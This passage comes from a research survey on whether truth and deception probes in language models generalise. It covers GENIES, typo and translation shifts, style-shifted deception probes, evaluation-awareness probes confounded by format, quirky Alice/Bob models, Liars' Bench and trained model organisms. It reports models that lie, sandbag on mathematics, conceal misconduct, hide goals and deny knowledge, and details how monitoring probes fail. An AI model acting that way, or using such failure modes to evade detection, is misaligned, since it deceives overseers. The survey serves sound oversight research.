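The probe fitted on clean statements does equally badly on the misspelt ones in both cases. In the left-hand case, a new probe works on the misspelt statements, so the activations still separate true from false, but along a different direction. More varied training data might repair the original probe. In the right-hand case, even a new probe fails, which suggests that the language model no longer represents which statements are true, so better training data would not help much.

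Pairing also lets testers compare each example with its own altered copy. If s is the probe's score, xᵢ an original statement and xᵢ′ its copy, the average change within a class c, such as the true statements, is

Δ_c = (1/n_c) Σ [s(xᵢ′) − s(xᵢ)]

An equal rise in every score affects only the threshold, but if true statements score lower and false statements score higher, the classes overlap more and AUROC also drops.

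These tests depend on knowing the label of each altered statement. Translation preserves a statement's truth value and negation reverses it, so both are usable. The alteration should also change only the intended property, which is harder to achieve. A French translation has a different number of tokens from the original, and statements rewritten by a language model take on that model's style.

### GENIES

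Clymer and colleagues built their GENIES suite in 2023 to study reward models, before most of the work on truth probes. Their main reward model was LLaMA-30B with its last layer replaced by one that gives each response a single score. They used 69 pairs of datasets of instructions and responses, in eight categories, and for each pair they trained the model on one dataset and tested it on the other.

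Six of the categories contain "extreme" shifts, in which the two datasets differ greatly but the researchers were not testing for a particular failure. The target dataset may require a different skill, contain better responses or harder questions, look less like internet text, use another language, or put the same skill in a new context. In one shift, the researchers train the model on Python programming problems and then test it on evaluating answers about US history.

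The other two categories contain "probing" shifts, each designed around a suspected failure. In one such shift, the better response is always the shorter one in the training data and the longer one in the target data. A model that has learned to prefer short responses will choose the wrong one on almost every target example. Only probing shifts are paired shifts in the strict sense, since programming and history differ in far more than one property.

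ChatGPT wrote at least part of most of the datasets. An undergraduate checked samples from seven of them and agreed with 93.8% of the labels on average, but with only 61% in a dataset of questions about which of two internet forum comments received more votes. Three of the 21 sampled programming examples had faults, including one with code comments that showed where every bug was.

The results on the extreme shifts looked excellent. When trained on programming problems, the reward model reached 87% elicitation on US history, meaning it was 87% as accurate as a model trained on history. When trained on ordinary Python, it reached 96% on problems in an altered version of the language.

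The probing shifts gave a different picture of the same training data. Clymer and colleagues tested models trained for extreme shifts on targets from the probing category:

| Training data | Target | Accuracy | Accuracy if trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 0.59 | 0.94 |
| Programming | Science questions that ask for a wrong answer | 0.42 | 0.95 |
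| Pattern puzzles | Riddles with a tempting wrong answer | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| Pattern puzzles | A test of sycophancy | 0.94 | 0.97 |

Chance is 0.50, so the model trained on puzzles almost always preferred the wrong answer to the riddles, though it resisted sycophancy well. In another test, the instruction was to name, without using capital letters, an animal that barks, and the prompt included an offer of $100 for a reply in capitals. Reward models trained on general instructions tended to prefer the disobedient reply in such examples. If Clymer and colleagues had built only extreme shifts, they could reasonably have concluded that their models had learned to judge whether a response follows instructions.

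They suspected that the models had learned to prefer responses that resemble internet text. The untrained rule described earlier picks the response with the lower perplexity (the more probable text). The trained models agreed with this rule on 70% of the target examples, but with the correct answer on only 66%. This explanation is incomplete, however. If the models had picked up the rule from their training data, they should have followed it more closely after training on datasets where it works well, but the correlation was weak (0.2).

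Clymer and colleagues also mixed a few target examples into the training data. For most of the shifts they tried, six examples out of 650 were enough to change the outcome completely. But the preference for short responses persisted even when 10% of the training examples contradicted it. Researchers can therefore use a paired shift to measure how strongly a model relies on a misleading feature, as well as whether it does.

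### Fifteen shifts chosen because they were hard

LLaMA-30B already did nearly as well as a model trained on the target distribution on many of the 69 shifts, so Clymer and colleagues selected 15 varied shifts for the benchmark on which standard fine-tuning generalised poorly. They also set two rules for what a method may do.

One rule requires methods to judge target examples one at a time, without grouping them into clusters. Each target dataset pairs clearly good responses with clearly bad ones, so an algorithm could find the two groups without learning anything from the source. Real data would not divide so neatly. The rule also excludes normalising each target dataset separately, as Burns and colleagues did when they transferred CCS. The other rule restricts adding new or altered training examples, because these could remove the difference a shift is meant to test.

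The most successful method was Mass Mean Shift, a form of difference in means. It uses the outputs of attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and keeps only the 48 heads that best classify the source data. Linear Artificial Tomography instead computes the difference in means on whole activation vectors. Contrastive Representation Arithmetic combines difference in means with the "Yes" and "No" contrast pairs of CCS. The standard method, LoRA, fine-tunes the model by training a small number of added weights.

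The scores below are Differential Elicitation, the gain over the untrained perplexity rule. The maximum on the 15 shifts is about 48%.

| Method | 15 selected shifts | All extreme shifts | All probing shifts | In-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass Mean Shift | 12% | 7% | 14% | 0.86 |
| Linear Artificial Tomography | 9% | 1% | 13% | 0.84 |
| Contrastive Representation Arithmetic | 9% | 3% | 10% | 0.85 |
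| CCS | 4% | −20% | 16% | 0.53 |
| LoRA | 4% | 7% | 9% | 0.94 |
| Random guessing | −1% | −24% | 8% | 0.50 |

LoRA had the highest in-distribution accuracy but scored only a third as high as Mass Mean Shift on the benchmark. Even Mass Mean Shift performed near or below chance on six of the 15 shifts, so none of these methods reliably distinguished instruction-following from the properties that accompany it.

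The selection of shifts biases the comparison against LoRA. Suppose two methods are equally good, and each independently has an even chance of scoring 0.80 or 0.50 on any shift. If testers keep only the shifts where one method scored 0.50, that method will average 0.50 on the benchmark and the other will average 0.65. The real bias is smaller, because the methods in GENIES tended to fail on the same shifts. But on the full set of extreme shifts, which was not filtered this way, Mass Mean Shift and LoRA tie at 7%. Mass Mean Shift still leads by 14% to 9% on the full set of probing shifts, which is better evidence that it has a real advantage against misleading features.

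One shift also strongly affects the benchmark average. When the better response changed from the shorter to the longer one, Mass Mean Shift scored 0.63 and LoRA 0.00. Random guessing would have scored 0.52, because the perplexity rule gets nearly every example wrong on this target. LoRA had evidently learned to choose the shorter response, while Mass Mean Shift was only modestly better than guessing. Without this shift, Mass Mean Shift's lead in the detailed results shrinks from 6.5 points to 2.5. CCS's 4% is also misleading. CCS had learned almost nothing, with an in-distribution accuracy of 0.53, but guessing scores well wherever the perplexity rule is worse than chance.

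No later study seems to have run truth probes on the whole suite. One obstacle is that some GENIES instructions ask for a wrong answer. The response labeled correct is then false, so a perfect truth probe would get every such example wrong. The probing shifts have been more useful as a model for designing tests than as a source of data, and several later studies have changed one property of the input at a time.

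### Negation and damaged text

Levinstein and Herrmann ran an early test of this kind by applying Azaria and Mitchell's network to negated statements. The network failed even on negated versions of the statements it was trained on. This result provides only the middle of the three scores described above, so it doesn't show whether the failure came from the probe or the language model.

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered statements from four datasets, including Azaria and Mitchell's. They negated the statements, added typing errors and stray punctuation, changed the word order to resemble Yoda's speech in *Star Wars*, and translated them into French and Spanish. For each altered version, they fitted new probes and tested them on that same version. They fitted more than 2,000 probes in all, using ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

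On Azaria and Mitchell's statements, negation did not lower the new probes' AUROC in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model's activations separate true negated statements from false ones, so the failure that Levinstein and Herrmann found came from the probe. Training probes on both affirmative and negated statements is a plausible remedy, and Marks and Tegmark's results on city statements support it.

The other alterations did lower AUROC, even though the probes had trained on the altered text. For typing errors, punctuation and word order, the drop grew with the perplexity of the text. Translation caused a larger drop without measurably raising perplexity, so perplexity isn't a general measure of how far a target is from the source. Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' representations of truth depend on familiar wording.

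They checked whether AUROC fell only on facts the models hardly knew. On exam questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly, AUROC started higher but fell at nearly the same rate. It held up well on marketing and sociology but fell quickly on school-level world history, which has longer questions.

Of the models tested with the non-linear probe, the 70-billion-parameter Llama lost separability fastest and the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 slowest. But the larger Llama models were slightly more robust when Haller and colleagues asked the models directly whether a statement was true, so the probe result need not mean that knowledge is less robust in larger models. A larger model's activation vectors have more dimensions, which makes it easier for a probe to fit chance patterns in its training data.

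Some of the alterations are also unlike anything a user would write. Testing with heavy punctuation noise shows that a representation can break, but gives little evidence of how often it would break in use.

### New languages and names

A change that leaves the relation between inputs and labels intact, as translation does, is known as a covariate shift. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, built or borrowed eight of these:

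- three tasks that ask whether a text contains a phrase such as "living room", with the texts translated into another language;
- three tasks about historical figures, such as whether a person is a politician, with altered names or with cartoon characters in their place;
- harder versions of two standard language tests, on grammar and on whether one text supports another.

None of the tasks concerns truth. The researchers compared two logistic regression probes on Gemma-2-9B, one trained on the model's activations and the other on the features of a sparse autoencoder. Each feature tends to respond to a recognisable topic, so the researchers expected the autoencoder probe to rely less on incidental patterns in the training data. On 300 shifted examples per task, it often generalised worse than the probe trained on activations.

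Readable features can help explain a failure. One feature detected "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French. Kantamneni and colleagues translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the feature responded most strongly to English and not at all to French, so it was relevant to the task but worked in too few languages.

The researchers also tested the more familiar explanation that the probes relied on irrelevant features. A language model ranked a probe's eight main features by relevance, and the researchers removed the lowest-ranked ones. This raised AUROC by 0.024 on one shifted task and 0.052 on another, much less than the shifts had lowered it. A probe can therefore fail under a shift even if every feature it uses is related to the right concept. Removing suspicious features, as *When Benchmarks Lie* also tried, would not repair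 such a probe.

### Eight writing styles

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) changes the style of a model's answers. Kumar gave four Gemma 3 models 1,000 factual questions, with instructions to answer either honestly or falsely, and fitted probes on the activations at the last token of each answer. Kumar then told the models to answer in eight styles, including those of a pirate, a child and a robot, with 200 honest and 200 deceptive answers per style.

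| Model size | AUROC without a style | Mean AUROC over eight styles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.000 | 0.652 |
| 4 billion | 1.000 | 0.759 |
| 12 billion | 1.000 | 0.609 |
| 27 billion | 0.993 | 0.485 |

The largest model's probe fell to chance. Kumar attributes this to larger models following a style instruction more faithfully, which moves their answers further from those in the training data. If that is right, the same instruction produced a bigger shift in the larger models, and the comparison across the four models partly measures how well each one writes like a pirate when instructed to.

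Kumar then added answers in four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four. Mean AUROC on the unseen styles rose to 0.979 in the 4B model and 0.983 in the 27B model. Kumar attributes the earlier collapse entirely to narrow training data.

Based on the paper's figures, the choice of layer seems to have mattered much more than the added styles. In the first experiment, the 27B probe read layer 27 and averaged an AUROC of 0.485 on the four styles later used as the test. In the second, Kumar selected layer 34, and a probe trained there without any added styles already averaged 0.921 on the same four. The change of layer thus accounts for a gain of about 0.44, and the added styles for 0.06. The added styles helped most where the probe was weaker, raising AUROC on sarcastic answers from 0.793 to 0.932.

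Before adding any styles, Kumar also found reason to doubt that the probes detect lies. In 29% to 41% of the examples where the model was told to deceive, it gave the correct answer anyway. The probes detected these examples as well as the real lies, with AUROCs between 0.998 and 1.000 for both groups, so they were apparently detecting the instruction to deceive. The style tests show that a probe can still detect that instruction when the style changes. This might be useful, but a model that lies without being told to receives no such instruction.

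### Typing errors near the reading point

Typing errors also affect probes that detect malicious prompts. David and colleagues added about three ordinary typos to each prompt, such as hitting a neighbouring key, misplacing a capital or typing a full stop instead of a question mark. They left the probe unchanged, so this is again the middle score of the three. A language model judged that the user's intent was unchanged in 94.6% of a sample of original and altered prompt pairs.

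For a linear probe on the last token of the message, AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, but the share of attacks caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. Malicious prompts' scores tended to drop below the threshold more often than benign prompts' scores rose above it. The two classes' scores had moved closer together, so resetting the threshold could not recover all the lost detections.

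David and colleagues traced the effect to the position of the errors. A typing error rotates the activation vector at the affected token by 43 to 56 degrees on average, but less than 15% of that rotation remains about ten tokens later. A wrong letter ten tokens before the position the probe reads rotated the vector at that position by 4.7 degrees. Replacing the final question mark with a slash rotated it by 26.4 degrees, not far below the average of 34.6 degrees between entirely different prompts.

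The researchers therefore appended a short fixed text to the message and read the activations after it, where the disturbance had subsided. This reduced the loss in detection from 12.0 points to 0.6. Adding misspelt prompts to the training data reduced it only to 3.7 points.

Spreading the errors over the whole message changed the ranking of the probes:

| Probe | Points lost, errors near the end | Points lost, errors in every second word |
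|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Linear, average of last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Small network, average over all tokens | 0.3 | 16.8 |

Of the three probes, the small network was the most robust to typing errors near the end and the least robust to typing errors throughout. A tester who tried only one arrangement would have recommended the wrong probe for the other. The denser errors are a stress test, since few users misspell half their words.

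### A template with opposite effects

A follow-up to the August 2026 test of small models examined whether format had caused the reversed rankings between role-playing and sandbagging. The original sandbagging answers were in a multiple-choice format with special tags. The follow-up replaced each one with the words "After considering the question, my answer is", followed only by the selected option.

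The experiment compared two ways of turning a response into a single vector, averaging the activations over all its tokens or over only the last four. Each had its own probe, fitted on the role-playing data. The results for 912 answers in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct were:

| Tokens averaged | AUROC, original answers | AUROC, fixed sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
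| Last four | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The same edit made one probe better and the other worse. The two changes differed by 0.400 (95% interval 0.350 to 0.448). The comparison and the four-token window were fixed before the test on this model, so the opposite effects are unlikely to result from trying many variants. Correcting a formatting error in the training dialogues left the difference almost unchanged, at 0.395.

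This result does not establish that format caused the original reversal. The fixed sentence is shorter than the original answer, puts the choice in a different place and omits the reasoning that had justified the label "sandbagging". In earlier trials on other models, removing the tags alone made little difference. Both probes were also still below 0.5 with the fixed sentence.

A score based only on which collection of questions an example came from, with no activations, predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.946. A probe could therefore do well or badly by reacting to the subject of the question. The experiment still shows that the effect of the template depends on which tokens the probe reads.

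### Crossing format with the label

An edit like the fixed sentence often changes several things, and format and label may be strongly correlated in the training data. A crossed design addresses the second problem by varying format and label independently. Two properties with two values each require four groups of examples, one for each combination. The city statements discussed earlier are a small crossed design because half of the affirmative statements and half of the negated statements are true.

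Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, used a suite of this kind to examine probes for evaluation awareness, which are meant to detect whether a model has recognised that it is being tested. Researchers had usually fitted these probes to separate benchmark questions from real users' messages. Benchmark questions tend to be multiple-choice or otherwise rigidly structured, while users write freely, so a probe that detected only structure would separate the two perfectly.

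Devbunova assembled four groups of prompts for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The two usual groups were benchmark questions and users' messages, matched in length. For the third, a language model rewrote suitable user messages as benchmark-style questions. The fourth consisted of opening lines from a dataset that tests dialogue skills, as a stand-in for tests in casual language. The table gives the share of each group that the probes classified as a test:

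| Probe fitted on | Benchmark questions | Casual test prompts | Users' messages | Users' messages in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two usual groups | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four groups | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

Averaging over one property gives the effect of the other. For the probe fitted on the usual groups, benchmark format raises the share classified as a test by (98.8 + 94.5)/2 − (0 + 0)/2, or 96.7 points. Being an actual test raises it by (98.8 + 0)/2 − (0 + 94.5)/2, or 2.2 points. The probe was detecting format almost exclusively. Formal language was not the cause, because the probe almost never classified user messages as tests when they were rewritten in an academic tone but without the structure.

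At first, the language model sometimes included an answer in the rewritten question, and the probe classified only 55% to 70% of these as tests. After Devbunova removed the answers, the share rose to about 94%. The rewriting had unintentionally changed more than the format, which hid part of the format's effect.

For the probe fitted on all four groups, the effect of format falls to 2.9 points and the effect of being a test rises to 95.7. Devbunova takes this to mean that a probe can learn the underlying concept once format no longer predicts the label. That conclusion is less secure than the negative result, because the second probe was tested in-distribution, on examples from the same four groups it was trained on. One language model wrote all the benchmark-style user messages, and all the casual tests came from one dataset, so the probe could have learned to recognise those two sources.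 Testing it on a new set of casual tests, or on rewrites by another model, would help show whether it did.

### What nobody thought to change

A failure on a constructed shift is stronger evidence than a success. One set of negated statements was enough to refute the claim that a probe detects truth in general, and comparing the probe with a newly fitted one showed where the fault lay. A success only rules out dependence on the property the tester changed.

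Testing every combination of k two-valued properties requires 2ᵏ groups of examples. Ten properties require 1,024 groups, or 102,400 examples at 100 per group. Most researchers change one property at a time, which misses failures that appear only when properties are combined, as in a sarcastic French answer with typing errors.

Researchers also choose which properties to change based on known failures. Clymer and colleagues took several of their probing shifts from earlier work on sycophancy and human-like mistakes. Kumar tested a probe on four unseen styles, but these were produced by the same kind of instruction as the training styles. Success on them is better evidence that the probe would work on a fifth style than that it would work on a new motive for lying.

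Some shifts are hard to build. Kumar planned another dataset in which models would deliberately fail tests of their abilities, but left it out because the models rarely followed the instruction to fail.

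## Tests on models whose beliefs are known

Testers can control how an input changes, but a lie detector's score also depends on what the model believes. Most recent tests count a statement as a lie if the model believes it is false. A false answer may not be a lie under this definition, because the model may be mistaken, training may have changed its belief, or it may have learned to give the answer automatically.

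Wrong labels can look just like a failure to generalise. Suppose a perfect detector moves to a new dataset where a share f of the answers labelled as lies are in fact sincere. The detector scores these like honest answers, so each of them ties with every honest answer, and

AUROC = 1 − f/2

If the model believes 40% of the statements labelled as lies, a perfect lie detector's AUROC falls from 1.00 to 0.80, and if the model believes all of them, the AUROC falls to 0.50. Wrong labels can also inflate a probe's score. Kumar's probes detected the instruction to deceive even when the model answered correctly, so a tester who labelled all those answers as lies would have reported near-perfect lie detection.

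Researchers therefore look for evidence of what the model knows that does not come from the answer under test.

### Alice's answers and Bob's

Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned each of eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on 12 datasets of two-choice questions, which produced 96 "quirky" models. Each model learns to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to follow a wrong but consistent rule when it contains the name Bob. Under Bob's rule for addition, a sum counts as true only if its first digit is one too high, so "37 + 15 = 62" is true and "37 + 15 = 52" is false. For regional capitals, the rule is to choose the largest city. The model's correct answers under Alice's name show that it can do the task.

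A probe fitted on Alice's prompts could track either the truth or the answer the model is about to give, because the two match there. In Bob's prompts they differ on only some questions. For example, "37 + 15 = 49" is false under both Alice's and Bob's rules. If the two rules agreed on half of a balanced dataset, a probe that tracked Bob's answers perfectly could have an AUROC of 0.5 against the truth, the same as random guessing. Mallen and colleagues therefore scored probes moved between the two names only on questions where Alice and Bob disagree. On those questions, an AUROC of 1 means that the probe tracks the truth, and 0 means that it tracks Bob's answers.

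They also calculated how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful answers a probe recovers:

gap recovered = (AUROC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe fitted with correct labels on Alice's prompts, and the floor is the AUROC of a probe fitted with Bob's labels on Bob's prompts. Easy questions are the easiest quarter of a dataset, and hard questions are the hardest quarter. For addition, difficulty depends on the size of the smaller number.

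| Fitted on | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Bob | Best method recovered 89% of the gap |
| Bob | Alice | Probes did not switch to the model's correct answers |
| Alice, easy | Alice, hard | Slightly lower scores; difference in means held up better than standard classifiers |
| Alice, easy | Bob, hard | Best method had an AUROC of 0.79 and recovered 75% of the gap |

In the last test, the floor was 0.53 and the ceiling was 0.87. Logistic regression on contrast pairs was the best method, and CCS recovered 54%. CCS recovered only 15% when the researchers fitted it on all questions under both names, even though they used correct labels to fix its sign. The extra questions made CCS worse, although working without labels was supposed to let it learn from questions that nobody can answer.

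The choice of layer mattered because probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues took the earliest layer whose in-distribution AUROC was at least 95% as far above chance as that of the best layer. If the best layer scores 0.90, the rule picks the earliest layer that scores at least 0.88. The rule needs no labels from Bob's prompts. But they proposed it after seeing that middle layers generalised better in these same models, so these results are not an independent test of it.

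Another method detects unusual processing rather than truth. For each question, the researchers collected the probe outputs from all layers and measured how far they were from their usual pattern on Alice's easy questions. This distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an average AUROC of up to 0.95. The difference in names alone probably doesn't explain the result, because the scores were lower on datasets where the models had barely learned Bob's rule.

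All of these shifts are narrow, changing only the name and the difficulty. The source and target come from the same dataset and normally share a prompt template. When Mallen and colleagues used a mixture of differently worded templates with Mistral 7B, the share recovered by CCS fell from 67% to about zero, while logistic regression on contrast pairs fell only from 87% to 83%. The models were also trained to give correct answers under Alice's name, which may have made the truth easier to find than in a model that learned to lie in some other way.

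### Liars' Bench

Quirky models give wrong answers in response to a single name. Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Kretschmar and colleagues, covers more kinds of lie. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes it as seven datasets containing 72,863 lies and honest answers, all written by four open-weight models. The benchmark defines a model's belief as what the model consistently asserts when nothing pressures it to lie.

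In five of the datasets, the models have no special training to lie:

- instructed deception and the convincing game, where the prompt calls for lies;
- insider trading, where the model conceals misconduct;
- harm-pressure choice, a set of multiple-choice questions with a hint of harmful intent;
- harm-pressure knowledge report, where the model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question.

The other two use model organisms, which are models trained to show a known behaviour. One model has information about the user's gender but denies having it, and the other gives false answers when a trigger appears.

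The benchmark varies what the model lies about and why. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two dimensions in a test suite for Anthropic. A model can lie about objective facts, about information in its prompt, or about itself. It may lie because the context encourages it, because it was trained to, or for reasons of its own.

Each detector's threshold is set so that it flags 1% of a control set of answers to ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. At that threshold, probes fitted on honest and deceptive instructions were near chance on most of the datasets. A language model that judged transcripts did best overall, but only a probe trained on the benchmark itself could detect false denials of knowledge in the knowledge-report dataset.

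For Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the benchmark's standard probe had an AUROC of 0.12 on the knowledge reports, meaning it ranked the answers mostly in the wrong order. Al Zami and colleagues found that a probe trained the same way at the middle layer ranked them well, so the reversal came from the choice of layer. The middle-layer probe still caught none of the lies at the benchmark's threshold, which was a problem with the threshold, since the ranking was good.

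Even a good ranking on this dataset is hard to interpret. In the Llama data, 125 of the 139 lies were denials of knowledge, so checking only whether an answer denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916. To remove that cue, Al Zami and colleagues selected 78 lies and 112 honest answers that all read "I do not know the answer." They also built a direction by contrasting questions whose answers the model knows with questions that nobody can answer, each followed by the same denial. This direction separated the lies from the honest denials clearly in two models, narrowly in a third and not in the fourth. But a detector could still be responding to differences between the questions in the two groups.

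### One detector for each kind of lie

If lies differ this much, a developer might do better with several specialised probes. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, using Gemma 2 9B and ten datasets, some from Liars' Bench. They trained each probe to tell whether the model was processing the same simple facts under an honest or a deceptive system prompt. The standard deceptive prompt instructs the model to pretend to be a deceptive person. They also wrote more specific prompt pairs for bluffing, concealment, evasion and other kinds of deception.

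| Probe | Mean AUROC over ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Standard prompt pair | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on 50 examples from each of three datasets | 0.721 |
| Best specialised probe for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

The largest gain was on questions from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict facts they otherwise state correctly. A prompt pair about dishonesty under pressure raised AUROC on these questions from 0.374 to 0.697.

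The 0.797 is an upper limit, since the researchers used each dataset's results to choose the best probe for it. If 20 equally good probes varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.05 on each dataset, the best would score about 0.09 above their average. Natarajan and colleagues also tested probes on synthetic data where they knew the kind of deception in advance, and the matching probe often beat the standard one. That is better evidence for specialised probes, but developers still have to know which kind of lie to expect. The whole-model detectors that Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned also worked best on familiar kinds of lie.

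In a sweep of 2,000 probes, the choice of prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variation in performance and the choice of layer only 2.7%. The sweep covered only three layers, so this result is consistent with the studies in which layers mattered a lot.

### Beliefs visible in the model's reasoning

At the UK AI Security Institute, Cooney examined seven families of open-weight model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. Their creators mainly needed models that behaved in a certain way so that people could practise auditing them. Many were also built from Llama 3.3 70B, which gives unreliable answers about itself. Even without special training, it falsely confessed to hidden goals and similar behaviour on 17% to 27% of yes-or-no questions.

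The institute trained 13 new organisms from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters, both of which write out their reasoning before they answer. The hidden behaviours were:

- avoiding requests that could increase animal suffering;
- praising work uncritically when the user seems to be an Anthropic researcher;
- inventing citations on AI safety;
- promoting itself over other models;
- believing that the user is female, or in another version male, and denying any such knowledge;
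- doing badly on mathematics questions in English but not in other languages.

For each organism, Cooney wrote a system prompt describing the behaviour and collected the model's answers to about 2,000 questions under that prompt. A stronger model made small corrections. Cooney then removed the prompt and fine-tuned the model on the corrected transcripts, including the reasoning.

To verify the organisms' beliefs, Cooney discarded every answer whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. Training had taught the organisms to write such reasoning, so one that was merely reciting it could pass this check. Cooney therefore also gave some of the organisms unfamiliar tasks where the belief matters indirectly. One task was to translate a user's sentence into French, where the form "allée" implies a female speaker. Gender organisms built on the older Qwen model acted on the intended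 belief in 60% of cases, and those built on the newer one did so in 78%. The mathematics organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new questions.

An earlier organism trained to believe that the user was female assumed a male user 23% of the time. Another, from Liars' Bench, correctly assumed a male user 49% of the time. The comparison somewhat favours the new organisms, because signs of the belief counted whether they appeared in the reasoning or the answer, and the earlier models wrote no reasoning.

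For comparison, Cooney also collected prompted lies about trivia, using 64 prompts that encouraged lying and 64 that encouraged honesty. He kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. He tested four detectors:

- a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, that reads the answer and the reasoning;
- a probe that follows Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, fitted on facts under honest and deceptive prompts;
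- a "Did you lie?" probe, which reads the model's activations as it answers that question;
- a classifier based on the probabilities of "yes" and "no" for 50 unrelated questions asked after the answer.

The unrelated-questions method comes from *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023). These are the median scores for the three detectors that do not read the reasoning:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
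|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge's balanced accuracy on the trained lies was 0.82. Cooney describes the "Did you lie?" probe as retaining the most signal of the other detectors, but it has the same AUROC on trained lies as the Goldowsky-Dill probe. The two probes differ in how well their thresholds transferred. Cooney set the thresholds of the three detectors in the table to flag 1% of ordinary Alpaca answers, and at those thresholds the Goldowsky-Dill probe was close to chance.

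The organisms in the two columns for trained lies differ from the trivia liars in what they lie about as well as in how they came to lie. To separate these differences, Cooney used the gender prompts without any fine-tuning. The Goldowsky-Dill probe and the unrelated questions were near chance in balanced accuracy, so they failed on this kind of lie even when the model had not been fine-tuned. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85, with an AUROC of at least 0.90, so its drop on the trained organisms probably comes from fine-tuning.

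All four detectors were better at detecting prompted lies in more capable models, across 31 models from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The rank correlations between capability and detector performance ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. It isn't known whether trained lies also become easier to detect in more capable models, because the model organisms were made from only two closely related models.

Cooney acknowledges that verifying a belief is itself a form of lie detection, so a test can include only lies that somebody can already detect in some setting. Here, beliefs were verified from the model's written reasoning, which the judge, the best detector, also reads. The judge may therefore lose its lead on a model whose reasoning also conceals its beliefs. The bias is less direct for probes, but a belief that a model writes out may also be easier to find in its activations.

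### Anthropic's dishonest models

Wang and colleagues at Anthropic used several kinds of evidence for belief. Their suite, published in November 2025, has five settings:

| Setting | How the model misleads | Evidence that it knows better |
|---|---|---|
| Harm pressure | Gives wrong answers when the user hints at harm | Answers the same question correctly when asked neutrally |
| Password lock | Does worse at mathematics without a password | Solves the problem at least 75% of the time with it |
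| Secret side constraint | Denies following an encrypted instruction | Obeys new instructions in the same code |
| Hidden goal | Denies exploiting biases in its training rewards | Reveals the goal when made to speak as another character |
| MASK | Contradicts facts while playing a role | States its belief when nothing pressures it |

The evidence is weakest for the hidden goal. Wang and colleagues are unsure how well that model understands its own goal, and therefore what the highest achievable score is. Detectors scored much lower on this model than in the other settings. This could be due to poor detection, the model's weak self-knowledge, or both.

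Detectors in this suite could not train on examples from the five settings. The simplest method, quoting a transcript back to the model and asking whether it contained false statements, had an average AUROC of 0.82. Fine-tuning the model on examples of honesty from unrelated situations and prompting it to be honest raised the average to 0.88. The models had learned to lie in certain situations but not to defend those lies when they saw them quoted, so these figures may not hold for a model that lies consistently.

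*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) found something similar in censored models, which nobody had trained for a lie-detection experiment. Asking the model to classify its own answers was a strong baseline, and probes also detected lies effectively with less compute.

Linear probes did less well in Anthropic's tests. Wang and colleagues followed the method of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, fitting probes on instructed lies and testing them on role-play. The original probe had scored 0.964 in Llama 3.3 70B, but the closest equivalent in Claude Haiku 3.5 scored 0.696. Reading only the last token raised the best result to 0.816. Probes also transferred poorly to the model with the hidden goal. The team dropped them after testing on that setting and MASK, so the negative results cover only two of the five settings, and probes received much less development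 work than the prompting methods.

The two institutes also define lying differently. Cooney requires the model to know that its statement is false in the context where it makes the statement. Wang and colleagues require only that the model know this in general, even if it was confused at that moment. If the model isn't representing its answer as false while writing it, a working probe that reads activations at that point has nothing to detect, but the result would still count as a miss under Anthropic's labels. Quoting the transcript back can prompt the model to reconsider the statement.

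### Reflexes, roles and changed beliefs

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) question whether existing tests contain the right kind of example. They focus mainly on strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief in someone to achieve something.

One objection from Smith and colleagues is that much apparent deception could be reflex. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators without any view of what they believe, and a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may simply have learned a response to the name. To tell the difference, testers have to change what the other party seems to believe and see whether the behaviour changes too. A dog that whines to be let into the garden, and keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, has probably just learned that whining works. Smith and colleagues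 warn that strategic and reflexive deception may have little in common inside a model, so a good detector of strategic deception could get a bad score because it doesn't flag reflexes.

Quirky models fit this description closely, since they make errors when a particular name appears in the prompt. But Mallen and colleagues test whether a probe reports the correct answer, which it should do whether or not the model's wrong output is strategic. The objection is stronger against detectors meant to recognise an intention to deceive.

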